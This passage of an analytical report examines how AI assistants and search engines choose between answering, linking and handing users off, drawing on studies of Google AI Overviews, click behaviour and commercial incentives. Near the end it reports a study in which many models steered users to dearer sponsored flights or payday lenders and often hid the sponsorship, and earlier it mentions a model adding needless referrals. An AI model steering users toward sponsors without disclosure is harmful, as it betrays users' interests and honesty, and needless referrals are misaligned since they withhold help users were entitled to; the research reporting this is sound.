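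Google has softer rules for two other situations. Overviews "may not appear" for breaking news, where the facts can change by the minute. Google also limits them in what it calls data voids, which are searches where the web has little good information. Neither rule depends only on the subject, since a local council meeting can be breaking news one day and have little good information about it the next.

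The news rule seems to allow AI overviews in many cases. Xu and Iqbal found that the share of searches with overviews spiked briefly around major events, and their busiest days included the Oscars and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Most of those searches were probably harmless. But if the same thing happened during a disease outbreak, people would see more AI summaries just when the facts were changing fastest.

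A question about where to vote is a good candidate for a fixed rule that the assistant links to the official lookup tool. The tool can find the polling place for the voter's address and show late changes. A wrong answer from the assistant could cause someone to lose their vote, and even a right one saves them very little effort compared with a link. The rule is easy to explain to the public and to test, since anybody can type the question and see whether the official site comes up.

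A rule that looks for "vote", "ballot" or "polling station" would wrongly flag "How does the Eurovision vote work?" and miss a voter asking "Can I still get in if I join the queue at five to eight?" A trained classifier would probably do better than a list of words, but it would still get some borderline questions wrong. The rule also has to send people to the right source, because one state's lookup tool is useless to a voter in another.

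Wrong answers get more attention than unnecessary referrals. If the assistant gives a wrong polling place, someone may post a screenshot and journalists may call, but a Eurovision fan who is sent to an election office just searches again. An operator who only reacts to complaints will therefore keep widening the rule. The operator has to sample blocked requests to find out how many the assistant could have answered well.

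Banning a whole subject can lose a lot of value. Suppose the system gets 1,000 questions about medical reference values, and is 99% likely to be right on 800 of them and 80% likely to be right on the rest. As before, a = 1, L = 9 and v = 0.7.

| Rule | Total value to users |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | 520 |
| Send everyone to a source | 700 |
| Answer only above the 0.97 threshold | 860 |

Banning a subject is better than answering every question about it, so a ban makes sense in an emergency or when the system's confidence scores are worthless. If the scores can separate safer questions from riskier ones, it is better to set a confidence threshold for each subject and answer the safer questions. Google's stated approach to health and money is closer to this, since it holds supporting sources to a higher standard instead of excluding those subjects.

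The audit's figures are consistent with that. Google showed overviews for 26.6% of health searches, almost twice the average, so it clearly had no general ban on health overviews. It showed them for only 7.5% of politics searches and 9.6% of law and government searches, and Xu and Iqbal read these low rates as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices.

That may be right, but sport got overviews only 9.8% of the time, and sensitivity is unlikely to explain that. The political searches may have been mostly names, which rarely get an overview on any subject. A better test would use matched questions, such as "How does a filibuster work?" and "How does the offside rule work?" If Google reliably summarised the sport questions but not the political ones, the likely reason would be a rule about politics.

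Evaluators should also try several wordings of each question. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" That difference is harmless in a question about pets, but a fixed rule for questions about voting or overdoses should apply however the question is worded.

### Instructions in words

Written instructions, such as Anthropic's passage on children's medicine, can handle requests that nobody listed in advance. A learned trigger would need very many clicks from parents to arrive at the policy in that passage, and might never do so. A fixed rule could express it only with a separate branch for each combination of missing facts.

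The drawback of a written instruction is that the model has to interpret it. An instruction to "refer the user to a professional when appropriate" leaves the model to decide when a referral is appropriate, and the operator can't easily tell whether a given reply broke the instruction. It is better to state both the condition and the response, such as "If the user describes signs of a stroke, give the emergency number in the first sentence." The instruction should also cover needless referrals, perhaps with "Don't suggest a doctor just because the question is about health."

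Instructions that push in only one direction tend to overshoot, as GPT-5.5's extra needless referrals in CARE-Bench showed. An operator should therefore test each new instruction on cases where it should change the reply and on similar cases where it shouldn't.

Models also differ in how well they follow instructions, as the tests with penalties, confidence targets and swapped search instructions showed. An instruction that has no effect on one model may have too strong an effect on the next, so old instructions need rechecking after every upgrade.

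Failures are harder to spot with an instruction than with a fixed rule, because the model may follow the instruction nine times out of ten, or follow it at the start of a conversation and drift from it later. A single test will usually miss this. The operator needs to test with repeated runs, long conversations and requests where two instructions conflict, such as "keep replies short" and "always explain when to seek urgent help".

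### Deciding which rule wins

A product that uses all three methods needs an order of priority. Suppose a user who is arranging dinner writes, "My chest has hurt since lunch, can you move the table to eight?" A trigger trained on past behaviour would probably classify this as a booking request, and an instruction to complete tasks without fuss would lead to the same result. The emergency rule has to come first, so that the reply starts with the ambulance number and leaves the booking for later.

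The same order should apply when the system learns. Eager engagement with summaries on a dangerous subject shouldn't be enough to lift a ban, and a person should review the ban and decide. A learned trigger can safely have more freedom to withhold answers because the user still gets the ordinary results, although withholding too often is also a problem.

After applying the fixed rules, the system can answer requests for a particular site with a link. The model can then draft replies to the remaining requests by following its written instructions, and a separate check can withhold any draft whose confidence is below the threshold for that subject.

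The operator should record which part of the system determined each response. If a nurse complains that she asked for a normal blood-test range and got only links, the cause could be a ban on the subject, a low confidence score or the model's interpretation of its instructions. The reply looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

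## Testing whether the policy serves users

A log of which part of the system chose each response helps an operator find faults, but it can't show whether users would have done better with a different response. That requires comparing the responses and checking what happened to the people who received them.

### Searches that end without a click

Searches that look the same in a log can have different outcomes for users. Suppose three people search for a pharmacy's closing time on a public holiday, read the reply and click on nothing. The first gets the right time and arrives before the pharmacy closes. The second sees only the weekday hours and gives up. The third gets the wrong time and arrives to find the pharmacy closed.

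Search engineers generally used to count a search that ended without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that many such searches succeed. They defined good abandonment as a search where the results page meets the user's need, so the user has no reason to click or search again.

Researchers sampled Google searches from autumn 2008 that had no click and no further search within 24 hours. They judged from each query's wording whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. It could for "1 USD in GBP" but not for "myspace.com", because that user wanted the site itself. In the United States, 54.8% of the abandoned searches on phones and 31.8% of those on computers could have been good abandonments, where the user leaves because the results page met the need.

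These figures are upper limits, because the real results pages sometimes lacked the answer. Someone who searched for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for example, would not have found a fare. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues cite lower estimates from Li and colleagues, who judged in 2009 that 36% of abandoned phone searches and 14.3% of abandoned computer searches in the US were likely good. These estimates are also guesses, because Li and colleagues hadn't asked the users.

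*Leaving So Soon* (2012) asked people why they had abandoned a search. In one in five cases, the reason had nothing to do with satisfaction; for example, the person's train may have arrived.

The ambiguity now affects a large share of searches. UCLA Anderson Review reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 were zero-click, meaning the user visited no outside website. That figure alone doesn't measure how many of those people got what they needed.

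Other signals help only a little. Williams and colleagues gave 60 people simple tasks on a phone, such as converting units, and recorded how they swiped and what was on the screen. Time spent on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, and people who swiped more were slightly less satisfied. A program that combined many of these signals could tell good abandonment from bad with 75% accuracy. Human judges making the same distinction from real searches and screenshots of the results agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

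Clicks are also ambiguous when there is an AI Overview. A long visit to a page listed below it may mean that the overview left something out, or that it made the user curious about a related topic. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected satisfaction ratings for 6,589 overviews through a pop-up on a commercial search engine and tested how well different measures predicted those ratings.

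| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Rule based on clicks and rephrased searches | 0.18 |
| Rule based on time spent | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues' own model, using the query, overview and behaviour | 0.46 |
| Four automatic scores of whether sources support the overview | 0.03–0.08 |

The low correlations in the last row may partly reflect errors in the automatic scores. But users also can't tell that a claim lacks support unless they open the source, so they may be happy with an unsupported answer. An operator who tracked only satisfaction would therefore get little warning of unsupported claims, while tracking only source support doesn't measure whether users wanted the answer.

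### Comparing all three responses

A better test is to try each response on people with the same kind of request and see how they get on. An evaluator could do it like this:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests, keeping any context the system had, such as the user's location or the earlier conversation. Group the requests by intent and by how much harm a mistake could do.
2. For each request, prepare the best answer, the best link and the best hand-off that the product can offer. Record separately which one the policy would have chosen.
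3. Assign people to the responses at random and ask them to complete the task.
4. Measure whether they succeed and how long the whole task takes, including time spent reading the linked page or waiting for a person.
5. Contact them later to ask whether they had to correct anything. Have an expert check what they now believe and judge any harm.
6. Combine these results into a value for each response, then compare the policy's choice with the best available one.

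The second step is necessary because ordinary logs contain only the response the system gave. If an assistant always answers questions about refunds, its logs contain no data on how users would have done with a link to the refund policy instead.

Each person should see only one response to a given request, since they would remember the first when they tried the second. Where possible, they should also have a real need for help. Someone paid to look up a medicine dose may check less carefully than a parent with a sick child would, or more carefully if they know they are in a test.

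For low-stakes requests, an operator can run the test on live traffic by overriding the policy for a small random share of users. It shouldn't do this for emergencies such as chest pain. Instead, clinicians can review the written replies, and actors can play patients to show whether the replies are understood.

Serious requests are often rare, so a simple random sample will contain too few of them. If questions about medicine doses make up 1% of traffic, a sample of 2,000 requests will contain about 20. The evaluator could collect 300 instead and give each one a fifteenth of the normal weight in the totals. The larger group makes it easier to spot an occasional dangerous reply, and the weighting keeps the extra questions from distorting the overall result.

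Steps four and five also need care. A link may look slow if timing ends when the user finishes reading, but it can save time overall if the page also has the form they need. In follow-up questions, a user who drove to a closed pharmacy will report the problem, but someone who still believes a false answer won't know there is one, so the expert has to check the facts too.

### Why the more accurate policy can be worse

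Answer accuracy covers only the requests that the system chose to answer, though it is attractive because it is easy to explain. Suppose an assistant receives 500 casual factual questions, 300 navigational requests and 200 questions about medical reference values. The values to users are the same invented ones as before. For casual questions, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a link 0.6. For navigational requests, a correct paragraph is worth 0.1 and the link 1. For medical questions, a link is worth 0.7.

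| Policy | Requests answered | Answer accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all casual questions, link for the rest | 500 | 95.0% | 890 |
| Answer casual and navigational requests, link for medical questions | 800 | 96.9% | 620 |
| Answer the 200 easiest casual questions, link for the rest | 200 | 99.0% | 816 |

The policy with the lowest accuracy has the highest value. If the system also answers the navigational requests, its accuracy rises because it adds 300 correct paragraphs. But those users wanted a link, and they lose 270 points of value in total. Neither accuracy nor a risk–coverage curve would show that loss. The most cautious policy makes only two errors, but it loses value because it sends people to a page for 300 casual questions that it would have answered correctly about 92% of the time.

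The evaluator can also calculate the highest total any policy could have achieved by choosing the best response to each request with hindsight. Suppose the system would have answered 190 of the 200 medical questions correctly. The best possible total is then 987, 97 more than the best policy in the table, and 57 of those extra points come from the medical questions. Answering all the medical questions wouldn't recover those 57 points, because each wrong answer loses 9 points and the group's total would fall from 140 to 100. The system would first need a better way to tell which answers were wrong. It therefore makes sense to compare a policy with other rules that use the same information, as well as with perfect hindsight.

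An evaluator choosing between two policies needs to test only the requests on which they disagree. The first two policies in the table differ only on the 300 navigational requests, so testing the other 700 would cost money without helping the evaluator choose. The evaluator should also repeat the calculation with different values for harm and links, since a small change in those guesses may reverse a close result.

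### Hiding AI Overviews from real users

No published test follows this whole procedure, but the field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) covers one part of it. Agarwal and Sen compared ordinary Google results with the same results without AI Overviews while people did their own searches.

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install an extension on their computer. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 took part in the experiment. They excluded 19 people who rate search results for Google, because their searches were unlikely to be typical.

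The extension assigned people at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people had AI Overviews hidden, with the other results moved up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so probably few changed their behaviour because they had guessed what the experiment was about.

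Agarwal and Sen posted a draft in April and revised it in June, but the main results hardly changed. The click figures in the table cover only searches that triggered an overview, including those where the extension hid the overview.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the first two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks on ordinary results per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
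| Clicks on ordinary results per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% fall in clicks on ordinary results and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. Both revised figures are slightly larger than those in the April draft. When a search didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension didn't affect behaviour in some other way.

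The 39.8% doesn't apply to all of Google's traffic, since most searches had no overview. Across all searches, the April draft gives 0.64 clicks per search without overviews and 0.52 with them, a fall of about 19%.

Hiding the overviews didn't measurably change clicks on adverts. These clicks were rare, at about 0.02 per search when an overview appeared, so the experiment could have missed a small change. The number of searches didn't change measurably either. People with overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and the margin of error in the April draft runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more when the overviews were hidden. The result therefore doesn't rule out Google's claim that overviews lead people to search more.

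After the first two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. In an interview in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen tells Seufert that about 60% of participants had kept the extension. People who lost the overviews clicked more than before, and people who gained them clicked less. This makes it hard to explain the main result as a chance difference between the groups.

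### Results by type of search

The June revision also separated the searches by intent. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* and PPC Land report these figures.

| Type of search | Share of all searches | Share with an overview | Effect of hiding the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 71% | 53% | 0.26 more clicks per search |
| Navigational | 18% | 15% | No measurable change |
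| Transactional | 12% | 6% | No measurable change |

The overviews appeared mostly on informational searches, where a written answer is most likely to be useful, but Google also showed them on about one in seven navigational searches. Those searches are worth checking individually because the user may have wanted only the link.

The lack of a measurable change in the last two rows is only weak evidence that overviews had no effect there. By these shares, roughly 25,600 informational searches triggered an overview, compared with about 1,800 navigational and 500 transactional ones, so a useful or harmful effect in the smaller groups could have gone undetected. Agarwal and Sen listed query type in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), before they had results, which makes it less likely that they tried many ways of dividing the data and reported only the most striking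 one. Their final sample was smaller than the roughly 1,500 participants they had planned for.

The effect on clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Hiding one of these increased clicks by 88%, while hiding one lower down made no measurable difference. This doesn't by itself show that Google could protect websites by moving overviews down the page.

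That might work, but the experiment didn't test it. Google chose where each overview appeared, and it may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. To test the idea, researchers would have to take searches that normally show an overview at the top and move the overview down for a random half of users.

### What "no measurable gain" means

After two weeks, the first two groups gave nearly the same average ratings, all about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. If AI Overviews greatly improved ordinary desktop searching, we would expect some difference.

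The survey could easily have missed a small benefit. Agarwal told Seufert that people might gain a little convenience during a search and not remember it two weeks later. The ratings also covered all searches, most of which had no overview. If overviews raised satisfaction by 0.3 points on the searches where they appeared, and people rated their average experience, the overall score would rise by only about 0.12 points. With roughly 320 responses in each group, and ratings that typically vary by about a point from person to person, a difference that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

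An average of zero can also hide benefits and harms that cancel out. Imagine that one overview in five saves the user 30 seconds, one in twenty misleads them and costs two minutes, and the rest make no difference. The average time saved is zero:

0.20 × 30 − 0.05 × 120 = 0

A policy that could identify the helpful fifth would still save people time. The experiment is good evidence that Google's current mix of overviews doesn't greatly improve how people feel about desktop search. It can't show that summaries never help, or which ones Google should keep.

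It also can't show how often overviews mislead people, because nobody checked what participants believed afterwards. Bink and colleagues' experiment with wrong medical overviews suggests that someone who read a false date would probably have rated the search as highly as someone who read the right one. Participants could therefore have been equally satisfied whether overviews left them better or worse informed.

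Measuring time directly would help. Agarwal and Sen registered time spent on the search page as one of their main outcomes, but the main results in the April draft don't include it. Even that measure would be incomplete, because a user might spend longer on the search page reading an overview and still finish sooner if they no longer need to open a website.

The results may not apply to phones. Li and colleagues found that good abandonment was more common on phones in all three countries they studied, partly because people using them often wanted a quick fact. Phones have improved a lot since 2008, but a summary could still help someone at a bus stop more than someone at a desk.

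The AI Mode group gives some idea of what happens when a written reply becomes the main response to every search. People who stayed in it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group. They also rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, information quality 1.15 points lower and ease 0.87 points lower.

Those differences are large, but many more people dropped out of this group than the others, and some installed another extension that took them back to plain links. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so satisfaction may have fallen more than the results show. But participants had to use AI Mode even when they just wanted a website, and people who choose it for a complicated question may like it much more. The result is a good reason not to force one kind of response on every request, but it is weak evidence about how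 people would like AI Mode as an option.

### Pew's observational figures

Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, had already found a similar difference in clicks without running an experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The data included 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an overview.

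| What people did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits. The researchers counted a browsing session as over if the person left the browser for at least five seconds. Someone who left could have found the answer, given up or switched to another app.

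Searches that trigger overviews differ from those that don't. Someone who asks a simple question may be unlikely to click a result whether or not Google shows an overview. Chapekis and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained. For a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when an overview appeared.

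The difference in ended sessions depended more on the type of search. When an overview appeared, the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher for searches that weren't questions, but only about 20% higher for questions. People often ended the session after asking a question even when there was no overview.

Pew's researchers don't claim that the overviews caused these differences, and no adjustment can account for every way that searches differ. They also collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches. Some overviews and links had probably changed by then. If someone clicked on a result that had since disappeared, the study would have counted the click as leaving Google for another site. This may be one reason the click rates were so much lower than in the experiment.

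The two studies' findings on links inside overviews are quite close, allowing for rounding. Agarwal and Sen found that these links produced about 8% of clicks, which Sen told Seufert was higher than Pew's 1%. But Pew's figure is a share of visits, not clicks. If people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a cited source in 1%, the cited sources received about a ninth of those clicks.

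### The dispute over click quality

According to PPC Land, Google rejected Pew's findings, saying they came from "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025), Reid responded to questions about how AI in Search affects website traffic.

Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* quotes the main part of Reid's reply about websites. She said that total clicks from Google's ordinary results had been "relatively stable" over the year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks". She defined these as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. Pixel Envy points out that she didn't explain what "relatively stable" meant.

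In an April 2026 interview, Google's Liz Reid argued that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves (reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*). If she is right, websites would lose visits but few interested readers.

In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen tested whether overviews mostly remove bounce clicks. If so, the extra clicks that appear when overviews are hidden should be worse than the others. They found no measurable difference in how often people went back to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds in both groups.

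When the overview was hidden, clicks rose from 0.37 to 0.62 per search, so about 40% of the clicks in that group were extra. If half of those extra clicks had ended within ten seconds, the share of very short visits in the group would have been about 31%. If all of them had, it would have been about 51%. The actual share was 18%. This doesn't rule out a small difference in quality, but it fits poorly with the idea that overviews remove mostly bounce clicks.

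Google could still be right about its totals without contradicting the finding that an overview reduces clicks on the searches where it appears. Reid compared one year with the previous one, while Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without overviews at the same time. If clicks per search fell by a sixth and searches rose by a fifth, total clicks would stay the same. Average click quality could also have improved over the year for reasons unrelated to overviews, such as better ranking.

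Sen also acknowledged to Seufert that Google may be measuring something the experiment couldn't. The extension didn't record purchases, for example, and the sample was too small to examine particular kinds of website. Agarwal assumes Google has run its own experiments on millions of users. If it has, it could publish the rates of quick returns and purchases for the same kinds of search with and without overviews.

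Even those figures would not fully settle whether users benefit, because a short visit can be a success. Someone who opens a pharmacy's website, reads the holiday hours and leaves after eight seconds has made what Google calls a bounce click, but they got what they wanted. An overview that gives them the right hours saves them those eight seconds and the pharmacy loses very little, but if the hours are wrong, they miss the visit that would have corrected the mistake.

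## Checking whether commercial interests have shifted the choice

Every operator has a financial stake in whether its assistant answers, links to a source or hands the user off. Each reply costs the operator money to produce, and it may earn more when the user stays, clicks an advert or buys something. That gives it a motive to choose a response that serves the user less well, but a motive isn't evidence that it has done so. An auditor has to work out which response is most profitable for the operator, then test whether the assistant's choices have shifted towards it.

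### How a worse result can pay

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), written when Google was still a university project, Sergey Brin and Larry Page said they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users. When they searched for "cellular phone" on their own prototype, the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They pointed out that a search engine that sold phone adverts would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also saw a more general conflict, because the better a search engine is, the fewer adverts people need to find what they want.

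Economists later worked out when such a bias would be profitable. Hagiu and Jullien's *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011) studies "search diversion", which means getting people to search more than they would like. One reason to do it is that an intermediary can earn more from each visit, though it gets fewer visits. Suppose a shopping site gets 1,000 visits a day and earns 10 cents from each, or $100. If it lists three other brands above the shoes the customer asked for, it may earn 13 cents a visit. It still earns more if the nuisance drives away 20% of its visits, because 800 visits bring in $104. If it loses 30%, it earns only $91. The other reason is that diversion can influence what the shops do, including the prices they set.

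Commercial influence is harder to check when a company owns some of the destinations it sends users to. De Cornière and Taylor (2014), in *Integration and Search Engine Bias*, modelled a search engine that sends users to publishers and also competes with them for advertisers. In the model, the engine is biased against publishers that show many adverts, even if it owns no publisher. Buying a publisher can lead the engine to favour its own pages. But the purchase can also reduce bias, because each extra user is then worth more to the engine, so it has more reason to attract users with good results. Google's ownership of a flight-search service therefore doesn't by itself show that Google favours that service at users' expense.

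Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) describe a less obvious motive. A search engine can distort its unpaid results in ways that make display adverts on other websites less effective, so that merchants will pay more to advertise in the search results. AI Overviews might have this effect, since people who don't visit a website can't see its display adverts. But the model wasn't about overviews, and it explains only why a company might gain, not what Google has done.

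Recommendations can be biased even without an advertiser. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) set out conditions under which a seller that recommends its own product to customers with different tastes will recommend purchases that reduce welfare. A shop that runs its own assistant is in much the same position.

### Adding revenue to the threshold

The formula for answering can show how much money it takes to change a choice. Let r be the extra amount the operator earns by answering instead of using the alternative, after paying for the reply, measured on the same scale as the user's gains and losses. The operator does best for itself and the user combined by answering when

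p > (v + L − r) / (a + L)

where p is the chance of being right, a the value of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one and v the value of the alternative. If the alternative earns more, r is negative and the threshold rises.

The scale of r depends on a judgement about how much the operator's money counts relative to the user's. If a right answer to a casual question is worth ten cents to the user, and the operator values its own cents and the user's equally, an extra two cents for the operator gives r = 0.2. An operator that cares only about users would set r to zero however much it earned.

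When r is 0.2, the threshold for a casual fact falls from 0.80 to 0.70. For a medical reference value, it falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, but the acceptable chance of error rises from 3% to 5%. The table shows how the choice changes for four requests. All the numbers are invented, as before.

| Request | Answer's value to user | Alternative's value to user | Extra revenue | Best for user | Operator's choice |
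|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual fact, 75% sure | 0.50 | Link, 0.60 | 0.20 for answering | Link | Answer |
| Casual fact, 85% sure | 0.70 | Link, 0.60 | 0.20 for the link | Answer | Link |
| How to fix a dripping tap, 90% sure | 0.80 | Plumber, 0.60 | 0.30 for the referral | Answer | Plumber |
| "instagram", 100% sure | 0.10 | Link, 1.00 | 0.20 for answering | Link | Link |

Revenue changes the choice only where the options are fairly close in value to the user. Someone who types "instagram" will still get the link unless a paragraph earns the operator an extra 0.9, so a test of such requests would probably show no bias. On any request where revenue changes the choice, the user's average loss never exceeds the extra revenue. But that average can hide larger losses for some users. If the system is 96% sure of a medical value and answers instead of linking, users lose only 0.1 each on average,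 though one in 25 gets a wrong figure.

### Incentives that pull in different directions

Answers keep people on the platform, where they can see more adverts or ask another question. Agarwal and Sen found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by about 40%. But Google's own results in October 2026 suggest that it doesn't always gain by answering.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported third-quarter search revenue of about $63 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. Growth in the previous quarter was 17% (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed the disappointing third-quarter growth to "lower monetization we're seeing in AI mode", according to *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026). *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) describes this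 as one of several reasons Google gave. Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the day after the results (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*).

At present, Google would earn more from a typical search on the ordinary results page than from one in AI Mode. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, says that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its earnings. If 6.8% of searches take place in AI Mode, as Similarweb's October data suggest, and each earned half as much as the ordinary search it replaced, search revenue would be about 3.4% lower. The real loss could be smaller, because some of those searches may be ones that users would not otherwise have made, and these add to revenue even if they earn only two cents each.

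Some outlets then reported that Google was pulling back AI Mode. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, traced the story to a single X post from October 30, in which a user said the AI Mode button had disappeared from one browser session but not from others. Search Engine Roundtable couldn't reproduce the disappearance, and Google hadn't commented. In the same week, Google extended adverts in AI Mode to ten more countries. Google tests its buttons all the time and may well have hidden this one from a few users, but there is no good evidence that it is pulling back AI Mode.

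The cost of writing replies also gives the operator a reason to limit answers. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 1,000 requests brings in two cents per request, however the assistant responds. Each extra page the assistant reads and each extra paragraph it writes reduces what the operator keeps, so shorter replies, fewer searches or a cheaper model would save money. The parent asking about a child's medicine could be worse off if the operator saved money by not having the assistant look up the label.

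Hagiu and Jullien, in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, find that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert them. A company that offers both a free and a paid plan faces a more awkward choice. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. Advertising can pay for the service, but it also makes the assistant less useful, and the company has to keep the plans different enough that people go on paying. An auditor should therefore test the free and paid plans separately.

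How advertisers pay affects which response earns the operator most. If they pay each time a user sees an advert, the operator gains from a long conversation. If they pay per click, it gains when the user leaves through a sponsor's link. If they pay a commission on sales, it gains by sending the user to a shop, even when the best advice is to buy nothing. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet for now, so it lacks that motive there, but it began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), those adverts reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

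US regulators treat an advert as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes that policy as a constraint on putting adverts inside replies. However, *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that users were looking for reduced their trust in the AI, because they saw the AI as less neutral. Honest labelling is still right, since users have good reason to trust a paid recommendation less, but an operator can lose money by doing it.

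Liability can lead to too many deferrals as well as fewer mistakes. After the Air Canada case, a company that runs its own chatbot has to expect to pay for wrong answers about its policies, but it will rarely have to pay a user who was worse off because the chatbot gave only a link. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) raises a different legal risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the platform's and developer's instructions above the user's. If a company gives an agent secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants, the agent could breach the duty of loyalty that the law expects of human agents.

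### Evidence from Google's flight box

The best-known evidence that a search engine's design can move users towards paid links comes from a quirk in Google's flight results. In *Google’s Exclusive Flight Search OneBox*, Edelman and Lai report that a search for "cheap flights from sfo to san" brought up a box promoting Google's own flight search, while "cheaper flights from sfo to san" did not. People typing either phrase presumably want the same thing, so comparing thousands of such searches gave a fair estimate of the box's effect.

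In the working paper, the box cut the click rate on unpaid results by 65% and raised it on paid adverts by 85%. The published version, *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016), gives a smaller effect. Clicks on adverts rose by more than half, and unpaid results lost about as many clicks as adverts gained. According to the working paper, the box most affected online travel agencies that were popular for these searches. Some may have ended up paying for visitors they used to get free.

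That is good evidence of an effect on clicks, and the effect would have earned Google money. It doesn't show that Google designed the box for that purpose. We also don't know whether travellers were worse off, because nobody measured the fares they paid or the time they spent. A traveller who found a cheaper flight in Google's box would have gained from it, even if travel agencies lost business.

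Other Google services had different effects. Chiou (2016), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust in Search Markets*, also found that adding Google Flights reduced clicks to competing travel agencies for general searches. But when Google added restaurant ratings from Zagat, which it had bought, clicks went up. Chiou suggests that the difference may come from the price information in Google Flights. A flight price can be all a searcher needs, whereas someone who sees a good rating may still want the restaurant's menu or address. An auditor therefore can't assume that everything a search engine adds to its results page takes visitors away from other sites.

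### What models do when told about sponsors

With a language model, researchers can change the instructions directly and see what happens. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt encouraged, but didn't require, each model to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price.

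Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows four of them, along with results from two other tests. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem and the prompt encouraged the model to promote study services. In the other, a person in serious money trouble asked for advice and the prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. Both prompts told the model to promote these services when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit.

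| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

The maths test comes closest to the choice between answering and handing off. Every model tried to solve the problem every time, so a referral to the sponsor never replaced the answer. Many also promoted a service the student no longer needed, which is a nuisance but does much less harm than withholding the solution. The result might differ for tasks that are hard for the model, where sending the user to a sponsor would be easier to justify.

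A model that passes one test may still fail another. GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service but usually suggested a payday lender. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender but recommended the more expensive flight over a quarter of the time.

Wu and colleagues also had users ask for a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Checking replies only for false statements would have missed this, because the automated judge found none about either flight.

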